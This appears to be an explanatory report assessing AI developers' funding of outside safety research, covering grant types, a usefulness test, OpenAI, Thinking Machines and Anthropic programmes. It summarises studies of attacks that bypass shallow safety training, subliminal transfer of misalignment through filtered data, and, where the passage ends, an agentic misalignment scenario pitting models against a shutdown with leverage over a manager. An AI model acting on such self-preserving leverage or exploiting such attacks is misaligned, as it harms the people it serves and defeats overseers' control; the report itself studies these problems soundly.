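# Does company-funded outside work on AI safety produce useful results?

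## Who pays for outside safety work, and what counts as useful

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ their own safety researchers and also support safety work by outsiders, including university groups, nonprofit laboratories, early-career researchers, testing firms, policy writers and campaigners. The support may be money, free use of the company's models, or several months of supervision by its scientists. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* described programmes for outside researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, though not all of the programmes focus on safety. People disagree about whether such work produces anything useful, partly because they disagree about what "useful" means.

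A developer is a company that trains leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside researcher is anyone who is not on a developer's staff while doing the work, even if the developer pays or mentors them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) defines it slightly more broadly, so that the system's actions should also fit human goals and values. Safety is broader still and includes preventing criminal misuse and keeping the models secure.

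Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some definitions require more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, expects systems that can do "most of what humans can do", including running profitable businesses and developing entirely new technologies. Singh describes superintelligence as exceeding human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. A claim that a project will help with AGI therefore depends on which of these systems the speaker means.

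### Why the question is disputed

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that large laboratories are uniquely placed to do alignment work that depends on the newest models and a great deal of computing power, but that they have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. Outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans, and those ideas would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working as models grew. On this view, funding outsiders helps a developer guard against what its own researchers overlook.

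But the developer also has an interest in the answer. A study showing that a model deceives its users could delay a product or invite regulation. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies control the data that researchers need, fund much of the field, and may face regulation because of what the researchers find. The influence they describe requires no fraud. Honest scientists take varied approaches, and a company can fund those whose approach already suits it and then leave them alone. Such funding choices produce a selection effect, shifting the body of research without anyone altering a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues nevertheless reject a complete separation of companies and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and carries their ideas into products.

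Evaluators that refuse company money can still depend on the companies in other ways. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes significant use of free tokens from developers (tokens are the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model). METR (2026) also describes a confidentiality policy that requires staff to use only public information when commenting on AI companies. The policy is sensible for people who handle other companies' secrets, but it means that an evaluator that takes no payment may still know things it cannot disclose.

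### The forms that payment takes

Money from the AI industry reaches outside researchers by two routes. Direct company funding is cash, model credits, computing power or mentoring that a developer provides. Share-derived philanthropy comes from foundations or individuals whose wealth is in AI company shares. These funders may gain when the company does well, but its managers do not approve the grants, so the two routes can create quite different pressures.

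The simplest form of direct funding is a cash grant. The developer names the areas it will support, and applicants propose questions within them. The researchers usually control publication, subject to the grant agreement.

Model credits are prepaid use of a developer's models, given in place of cash. The developer usually sets the list of topics, while the researcher picks the question and publishes the answer. The conditions can still limit what researchers study. Anthropic offers credits, normally $1,000 worth, for safety topics it considers "high priority", according to its page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The credits work only on its standard models, and recipients get no exemption from its usage policy, so the company may take action against the accounts of researchers who provoke a model into bad behaviour. Researchers who already collaborate closely with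 an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, which favours people with contacts inside the company. OpenAI runs a similar scheme with its own list of interests, but also invites proposals on other questions. Organisations can receive this kind of support too. MATS, a research training programme, received OpenAI product access in March 2026 that its *Financial Transparency* page values at $120,000.

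A mentored fellowship provides a stipend, model access and regular supervision. The fellow and mentor normally choose the research question together, within priority areas the company has chosen. Publication is the expected outcome, but a fellow who relies on the mentor for ideas, and perhaps for a later job, has reason to heed the mentor's opinion of what is ready to publish.

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and an administrator chooses the projects with the help of expert reviewers. This gives each donor less direct control over what gets studied. The researchers generally publish their own results. OpenAI said its contribution to one such fund, the Alignment Project, did not influence the selection process.

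Evaluation contracts leave the developer with much more control. The developer decides which model or safeguard an outside firm will examine, though the firm often chooses its own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes a contract clause that requires assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result, but the clause itself doesn't specify the grounds for refusing approval. Another excerpt relaxes the confidentiality rules for noncommercial research on publicly released model versions, so the contracts are most restrictive for testing before release, when a bad result could still stop a launch.

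Other arrangements would give the assessor more power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses assessments in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to internal models or records. It recommends that the developer be allowed to remove only sensitive information from a report, and that the assessor keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affects the conclusions.

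Evaluators disagree about whether to take AI companies' money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair payment, as in established industries, while METR declines payment. If companies don't pay, only groups with rich donors can do the work. If they do, evaluators may become too lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares this danger to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when firms that competed for their clients' contracts drifted into approving whatever they saw. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund evaluations instead, but there is little evidence so far on how well those models work.

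When donations come from wealth held in a developer's shares, a foundation's staff or an individual donor chooses the project, and the recipient usually controls publication. The developer has no contractual say, but the amount available may still depend on how well the developer does financially. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety money depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

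Paid advocacy is a different kind of work because its purpose is to persuade. A developer, or an organisation it finances, pays policy writers, video makers or campaign groups to make a case to the public or to legislators. The payer usually picks the theme and may approve the text. Readers can check the factual claims, but repeating a true claim to a large audience does not produce new knowledge.

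### A five-step test of usefulness

A usable result is a finding, tool or argument that others have checked and that someone has used to build, test, govern or decide. To credit the funding with that result, one must also ask what would have happened otherwise. This gives five steps:

1. The researchers published the work in enough detail for a stranger to follow it.
2. People other than the authors and the funder checked it, for instance by repeating the experiment or looking for errors in the argument.
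3. Someone used it, perhaps by running the test on a new model or by building a further study on it.
4. It changed a decision at a company, a regulator or some other body.
5. It would not have happened, or would have come later or in a worse form, without the money.

Suppose a developer gives a university group $50,000 to write a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that measures whether chatbots admit when they are unsure. The group publishes a paper with 400 questions, and the developer lists it among the year's achievements. Nobody outside the group reruns the test, so nobody notices that many answers in the answer key are wrong. Other researchers cite the paper in their introductions but use a different benchmark. The developer's release team never opens the paper. The group had already won a public grant for the same project and would have done it without the developer's money.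 Being public is the only criterion for useful work that this project meets.

A company can also use outside work without letting it influence a decision, for example by running an outsider's test on every new model and releasing them all whatever the score. OpenAI's account of its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, describes a more favourable case. Before release, OpenAI staff deliberately trained the model toward dangerous abilities to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the procedure and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them, recorded which ones, and explained why it rejected the rest. This documented use of outside work changed how OpenAI tested the model, but the company did not describe a change in its decision to release it.

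Work can skip a step and still be useful. For example, a confidential report may lead a developer to fix a dangerous flaw without anything being made public. But outsiders then have only the developer's word that this happened.

The fifth step is to estimate the funding's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the money and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome directly, so the best substitutes are comparisons with applicants who narrowly missed a grant, or evidence that a project had no other offer. In its statement about the Alignment Project, OpenAI claims that its grant increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support in the current round. That is plausible if good proposals are waiting for money, but it leaves open whether another donor would have stepped in later and what the researchers would have done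 in the meantime. The effect could even be negative if a fellowship drew someone away from a more important question that no company would fund. A project that fails this step may still be excellent research, but there is less reason to credit the funding for it.

### Paper counts and unwelcome findings

Funders often report how many papers their programmes have produced. This number is available within a year and takes an afternoon to compile, whereas independent checks may take much longer and decisions inside companies leave little public evidence. Campus Technology noted that OpenAI expected its safety fellows to produce outputs such as papers, benchmarks or datasets, but gave no details of how their findings would enter product decisions. Some comparisons cover only the inputs to research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), for example,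 records the access, mentoring and funding that each developer offers.

A paper count is evidence only for the first step of the test. It gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one, and two funders can each claim a paper that both supported. Citations are somewhat better evidence, but a citation is often only a passing mention. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined how scientific papers engage with the AI models they cite, and estimated that about 64 percent mention a model without applying it. The study covered AI models in science generally, and a language model did the sorting with imperfect accuracy, so the figure does not transfer directly to safety papers, but it does show that citation counts can greatly overstate use.

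A finding that the funder would rather not have seen is also evidence that the researchers were free to report what they found. If independent researchers published unwelcome results in 40 percent of their studies, and researchers under a company's control did so in 5 percent, one unwelcome result would multiply the odds that the researchers are independent by eight (40 divided by 5). These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others. One welcome result would multiply the odds by about 0.63 (60 divided by 95), which is weak evidence because both groups mostly produce welcome results. Ten welcome results in a row would cut the odds to about a hundredth, provided that the studies are separate from one another.

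It is not always obvious which findings are unwelcome to a developer. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) asked what technology leaders had to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. A general finding that AI is powerful and dangerous may suit a developer that wants to appear both capable and responsible. Evidence that a particular safeguard fails, or that the company has broken a promise, is more clearly unwelcome. Even then, the developer may welcome a private report of a flaw it can still fix, but be less happy to see the flaw made public.

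A finding that is unwelcome to the funder can still be wrong, because independent researchers make mistakes, so outside checking remains a separate step. The choice of whom to fund can also bias a programme before there are any findings to suppress. A programme could publish every result in full but fund nobody who wanted to ask the awkward question. To detect this, a reader has to examine the calls for proposals and the lists of winners as well as the papers.

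## Grants made directly by OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants are hard to examine in that way because OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of winners, although the call for proposals is public. In December 2023, the company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the same problem, ran the programme. According to the launch post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the team wanted help because developers train models to behave well by having people judge their answers, and nobody could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code from a superhuman model. OpenAI believed that such systems could arrive within ten years.

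According to its *Superalignment Fast Grants* application page, OpenAI offered universities, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The deadline was 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks. It asked recipients for a short email every quarter and expected them to make their results public. OpenAI's testing contracts are much stricter, because they require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing.

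Some of the money came from outside OpenAI. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, but cited no evidence for the split. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. The programme also included more than $2 million that the team had meant to award as prizes, according to a note on its talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The change probably helped researchers who had no other funds, because they could get money for work that might fail instead of having to finish it first.

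The launch post named three main research directions. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, for instance to build a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. Weak-to-strong generalization, which was listed first, was the team's own new project. The team trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman systems, to see whether the strong models could outperform the weak ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* acknowledges that the stand-in is imperfect, because future models may find it easier to imitate human errors than today's strong models find it to imitate the errors of weak ones. Paying outsiders to work on the method could expose its faults, but it also drew them towards an approach that the team had already chosen. The list was open-ended,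 though, and also mentioned honesty, robustness against attacks and new tests.

### What the grants produced

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, about 1.9 percent, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems*. Fifty grants from $10 million would average $200,000, the amount the professor, Yu Meng, received. Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labelled data, and to compare training data from people with training data from AI. This work is close to the weak-to-strong problem, but the announcement describes only his plans.

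Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda of Princeton University held a Fast Grant while they worked on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a study of why simple tricks defeat the safety training of chatbots. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the researchers found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal, that figure fell to 2.1 percent, so a few opening words were almost enough to make a model without safety training look safe.

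The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero but leaves the second at one, the product is zero and the model passes an ordinary safety test. But if anything gets the model past the first token, its training does nothing to stop it from completing the answer.

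Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the model's answers. They trained the Llama model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep it useful. The success rate of attacks that write the start of the model's answer fell from between 42 and 57 percent to less than 5 percent. An automated attack that searches for text to add to the request still succeeded 18.4 percent of the time, down from 36.5 percent. The model lost little of its general usefulness.

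Qi and colleagues also designed a protection for companies that let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own data. The method keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens in an answer close to their original values and lets later ones change more freely. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 88.9 percent of the time without the protection and 4.6 percent with it. On harmless data, the protected model learned nearly as well in two tasks, but it solved 37.4 percent of school mathematics problems instead of 41.7 percent. They tested only two small open-weight models, Llama and Google's Gemma, and warned that attackers might adapt.

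The paper came with public code and passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites it two years after its release. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tackles the same problem differently, by inserting into a half-written answer the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn and then reading the model's internal state at those points. The signs that the model recognises harm grow clearer as the answer gets longer. This complicates the Princeton account, since a model may register harm deep into an answer and still continue writing it.

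It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without OpenAI's money. The paper appeared in June 2024, less than four months after the application deadline, so the work had probably begun before the grant arrived. The grant supported two of the eight authors, both students, while Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied the computing power. The grant may have given the students more time to work on the project, but the project would probably have gone ahead without it.

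According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the grant would fund doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's planned research on interpretability. Venhoff was later the first author of *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers found directions in a model's internal activity, which they called steering vectors, that correspond to habits of reasoning such as going back over a step, expressing uncertainty or testing an example. In both of the DeepSeek models on which they reported, adding a vector while the model worked on 50 new problems made the habit more frequent, and subtracting it made the habit less frequent. A similar method might one day help to detect or suppress deception, but the researchers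 tested only harmless habits.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites Venhoff's result as background for studying how training changes a model's reasoning. The researchers trained their own vectors, so the citation shows that the idea spread, but not that anyone repeated the original experiment. It is also uncertain how much the grant contributed to the result, because Oxford linked the money to Venhoff's research agenda rather than to a particular paper. The acknowledgements of a later Venhoff paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), credit the MATS training programme and mention no OpenAI grant.

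Acknowledgements can also make a grant look more productive than it was. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one author and support for the others from funders that include Google, the US National Science Foundation and the foundation Open Philanthropy. A simple count of papers that acknowledge OpenAI grants would credit OpenAI with the whole paper.

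Without a list of winners, nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share of the 50 projects published anything. Projects that a university advertised or that led to a well-known paper are easy to find, but they are probably better than average. A list would also show which research directions OpenAI favoured and whether it funded anyone who wanted to investigate OpenAI itself. OpenAI could use the 2,650 rejected proposals to compare winners with near misses, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

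### The end of the Superalignment team

By the time the Princeton paper appeared, OpenAI had dissolved the team behind the grants. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the team in mid-2023 and pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If OpenAI kept to its own timetable for decisions, the team was dissolved about two months after it chose the grant winners.

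The grants survived the team's dissolution, and Oxford announced its award six months later. The dissolution was more likely to have hurt OpenAI's use of the results. OpenAI had planned to put winners in a shared Slack workspace with its researchers and to arrange office hours. Such contacts matter because a company rarely builds an outside finding into a product unless someone inside reads it, repeats the experiment on the company's models and argues for the extra cost. Sutskever and Leike had the seniority to make that argument, and both had contributed to the launch post.

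Some related work did continue at OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper of July 2024 on using models to find mistakes in code, is effectively scalable oversight research, and its authors thank Leike and Sutskever for their "vision of superalignment". So the company still had staff who could have used the grantees' results. The Princeton protection for fine-tuning would be a good test of whether they did, because Qi and colleagues suggested it for services such as OpenAI's, but OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it tried the method. Google DeepMind may have had easier access to the findings, since three of the Princeton paper's authors worked there.

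Later reorganisations made it even harder for outsiders to keep a contact inside OpenAI. The Next Web reported that the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded the Mission Alignment team, Superalignment's successor, in February 2026. Mission Alignment had lasted 16 months, and a doctoral project can easily take longer.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

In April 2026 OpenAI announced a new programme for outside researchers, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and has no results yet. OpenAI (2026) listed the priority areas as safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving methods, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, "among others". The company wanted work that matters for both existing and future systems. But the list does not name the control of superhuman AI, which was the whole subject of the Fast Grants,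 and most of the listed topics would help with models already on sale.

Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and regular mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. OpenAI expects them to work full-time and to finish with a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The fellowship lasts less than five months, which is enough time for a benchmark or a well-defined experiment but very little for a new theory. A fellow who must produce something by February also has good reason to avoid questions that may not yield a result.

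The fellowship includes model credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Fellows will mostly use open-source models and the same public services as any customer, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* (2026). They can look for flaws in released models, but they cannot examine unreleased ones or check whether the company's internal monitoring works. Mentors can tell them which problems OpenAI most needs to solve, but fellows will have to rely on those mentors to try any solution inside the company. However, because fellows will see few company secrets, OpenAI will have fewer legitimate reasons to hold back their papers.

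The announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They described the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and reported that the company's US tax filings no longer named safety among its main activities. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media, and The Next Web questioned whether an outside fellowship could replace alignment research within the company. OpenAI said the fellowship was meant to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent". It had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web's article appeared.

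The timing is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. A programme with a partner organisation, office space and a full timetable takes far longer than a few hours to arrange. But the reporters had already asked OpenAI for interviews, so the company knew an article was coming and could choose when to announce the programme. The doubt about replacement is more serious, because even very good fellows cannot do research that depends on models and records they are not allowed to see.

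The fellowship is one of several ways OpenAI funds outsiders. OpenAI has also given £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that it pays for think-tank projects on the effects of AI. Other developers often have researchers work more closely with their own staff. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes Google and DeepMind programmes that place students and fellows on research teams for several months. Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through academic partnerships, grants and residencies.

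### Payment in model credits

Model credits are most useful to researchers who already have salaries and lack only access to a model. For example, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges support from Flemish, European and American public funders, and thanks OpenAI for the GPT-4o credits that "enabled our experiments".

But credits restrict a project in ways that cash does not. The Princeton researchers had to retrain their models, and the steering-vector study required changing a model's internal activity while it ran. Both projects used open-weight models from companies other than OpenAI. Credits for an ordinary chatbot service, which takes in text and returns text, could have covered side tasks such as grading answers, for which the Princeton group used GPT-4, but not the retraining or the steering. A cash grant can pay for a computer that runs any company's open-weight model,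 or for a researcher who doesn't need a computer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes credits that do allow this deeper kind of work. In August 2026 the company, which had recently released its open-weight Inkling models, offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, for safety research on open-weight models. That is fifty times the $1,000 that Anthropic normally gives. Thinking Machines says its list of suggested topics is not exhaustive.

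The company suggests fine-tuning a model on defensive computer security and measuring whether its ability to attack also improves. It also suggests building safeguards that survive later fine-tuning by somebody who wants to remove them, studying how training on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour elsewhere, and using hostile fine-tuning to estimate the worst that a released model could do. These are important questions and Tinker is a sensible tool for studying them, but they also bring researchers to the company's product.

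Suppose a small group could either test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning or interview hospital staff about how they notice an AI system's mistakes. The group thinks the interviews matter more, but it has no money for either. Fifty thousand dollars in Tinker credits would cover the computing for the safeguard project and none of the expenses of the interviews, so the group will probably study safeguards, even if nobody at Thinking Machines rejects the interview project. The group will also write its software around Tinker, which makes it a likely customer when the credits run out. The grant also costs the company less than its face value if the normal price of the service includes a profit.

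The company does invite some results it might not welcome. In its section on tamper-resistant training, it says that negative or impossibility results could help establish what lasting safeguards can achieve. A proof that no safeguard survives determined fine-tuning would be awkward for a company that has just released open-weight models. However, the topic is listed under "Making models safer to open", a heading that presupposes developers will keep releasing open-weight models. A researcher who suspects that some models should stay closed could still apply, but would be using the company's credits to argue against its business.

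## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's Fellows Program pays outside researchers to do full-time research for several months, gives them mentors from the company's staff and covers the cost of their experiments. The first fellows started in early 2025, so other researchers have had time to test their results.

### From application to paper

Applicants provide references, take technical tests and discuss research with interviewers. Constellation, the nonprofit that also hosts OpenAI's fellows, manages the applications. Fellows must program well in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. Anthropic reports that people from physics, mathematics and computer security have done well.

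Anthropic's researchers then pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentors. Their choice is limited to questions that fit the company's priorities and that someone on its staff wants to supervise, which could cause a selection effect.

Anthropic promised the first cohort weekly research meetings and discussions on Slack, and allowed fellows to use only open-source models and public model services. By 2026, according to Anthropic, fellows "primarily" used such tools, which allows for exceptions. Working with public models keeps fellows away from the company's internal systems but makes their experiments easier for outside researchers to repeat.

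The goal is a public result, usually a paper. Anthropic wanted every member of the first cohort to write one as first or joint first author. It does not specify in its job postings whether it can delay or veto publication, but mentors are often co-authors, which adds to their influence over what fellows publish.

Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, who would work for six months. It offered each fellow $2,100 a week, plus a shared research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month. Fellows in 2026 work for four months, with a possible extension. Anthropic pays those in the United States $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, plus other research expenses.

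The programme has also grown beyond safety. When Anthropic recruited for May and July 2026, it still said the purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research". In a later posting, the purpose is to foster "AI research and engineering talent", and the five tracks are AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. An announcement from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, covers the same areas for January 2027, with the economics and societal impacts track now attached to the Anthropic Institute.

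Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Fellows in the reinforcement learning track may build tasks that make Anthropic's Claude models safer, or ones that only make Claude better at the fellow's own specialty. Anthropic calls some projects "capabilities-focused" and directly supports the fellows working on them, while Constellation supports the safety and security fellows. A count of all Anthropic fellows may therefore overstate how many people work on safety.

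### Anthropic's own figures

More than 80 percent of the first cohort produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The number comes from Anthropic, which first applied it to its "previous cohorts" and later to only one of them. Anthropic has also reported that more than 40 percent of earlier fellows received a full-time job offer, though some may not have accepted. A later posting gave a range of 25 to 50 percent.

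By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent had published work from their fellowship and that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work on safety. Recent fellows may still be writing, and some people who "produced" a paper may not have published it, so the drop from 80 to 65 percent does not necessarily mean that later cohorts did worse. Anthropic gives no breakdown by cohort or track, and no outsider appears to have checked any of the figures.

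If the 65 percent figure is correct, more than 130 fellows have published something. One project produced AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money.

### Subliminal learning

Outside researchers have examined one of the fellows' discoveries in unusual detail. Developers often make a smaller or cheaper model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They released the study in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

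In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

Training on thousands of number lists could itself change a model's answers, so the researchers also trained a control student on numbers from a model with no special preference. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Computer code also transmitted the preference. In another version, the teacher was misaligned,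 and the student produced harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, so the signal seems to depend on details that the two copies share. If the numbers contained a coded description of owls, a different model might be able to decode it too.

The study also explains this result mathematically. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small training step, v. The teacher's output on any input then changes by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each parameter affects the output. A student with the same starting parameters has the same J. Training the student to imitate the teacher on that input changes its parameters by a small positive multiple of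 JᵀJv. The overlap between this change and the teacher's step is the same multiple of vᵀJᵀJv, the squared length of Jv.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the trait or stays neutral, whether the input concerns owls or numbers. But a student that starts with different parameters has a different J, so the two matrices don't combine into a square and this result is no longer guaranteed.

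This argument covers only one small training step, while real students take many. It also assumes that the teacher got its trait from training, but the owl-loving teacher only received an instruction, which did not change its parameters. *Beyond Owls* (2026) helps to address the second problem. It reports that a steering vector, like those in Venhoff's experiments, can often reproduce the effect of such an instruction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in the same direction.

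*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), from the University of Zurich, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher model. It used open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offered the fine-tuning service behind the main GPT-4.1 results. The original code ran with few changes, and Alibaba's Qwen model showed the effect. But for some animals, including dogs and elephants, student models became less likely to favor the animal their teacher favored.

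Preferences for politicians passed from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student model whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

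The signal would be hard to catch by inspecting the data. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) suggests that much of the signal is quite simple. The researchers replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers, and 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived in three small models. A slight change in frequencies may be too faint to spot in one list and still add up over thousands.

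*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) challenged the importance of the effect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The add-on's "rank" limits how complicated its changes to the model can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

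The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when it had none, compared with 8.9 percent before training.

The Zurich replication also used LoRA, so it does not resolve this challenge. Whether the challenge applies to the GPT-4.1 results is also unclear, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service worked. The mathematical argument rules out a small step away from the trait but does not guarantee a noticeable step towards it, so it is compatible with the effect disappearing under full fine-tuning. When Nief and colleagues tried higher LoRA ranks, they also found the effect for more animals than the original study had. Subliminal learning does occur, but less reliably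 than the first results suggested.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a very simple trait. *Beyond Owls* describes a more complicated one. A student learned to answer in French after seeing a female name, although its training data contained only numbers. One version of the experiment used 4.5 million number sequences, 450 times as many as a Zurich student received. Another used 90,000 but gave the student the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens instead of only the token the teacher chose. A developer could easily have that much data, but accidental transfer of this kind seems less likely than the owl experiment might suggest.

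What the student acquires is also unclear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained only on numbers had internal representations of unrelated images that moved closer to the teacher's animal or colour. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated it. But in text, students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite. The numbers may therefore transmit an association with owls more easily than an opinion of them.

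The practical danger depends on whether the teacher and student models share a starting model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that its own pairs always did, whereas distillation in practice often involves different starting models. A developer that uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same starting parameters would be more exposed, and filtering the text may not be enough to remove a bad trait.

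The study does well on the first three steps of the usefulness test. The team published it with working code, independent groups reproduced and criticised it, and other researchers have built on it. Developers that have changed a training procedure because of it are much harder to find. It is also uncertain how much difference the program made. One of the mentors, Owain Evans, leads Truthful AI, a separate research group, and the main experiments used OpenAI's public service. The team might have found the money elsewhere, although perhaps not as quickly.

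### Agentic misalignment

Fellows also worked on a study of agentic misalignment, which occurs when a model acting on its own does harm deliberately, either to protect itself or to achieve a goal. The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair.

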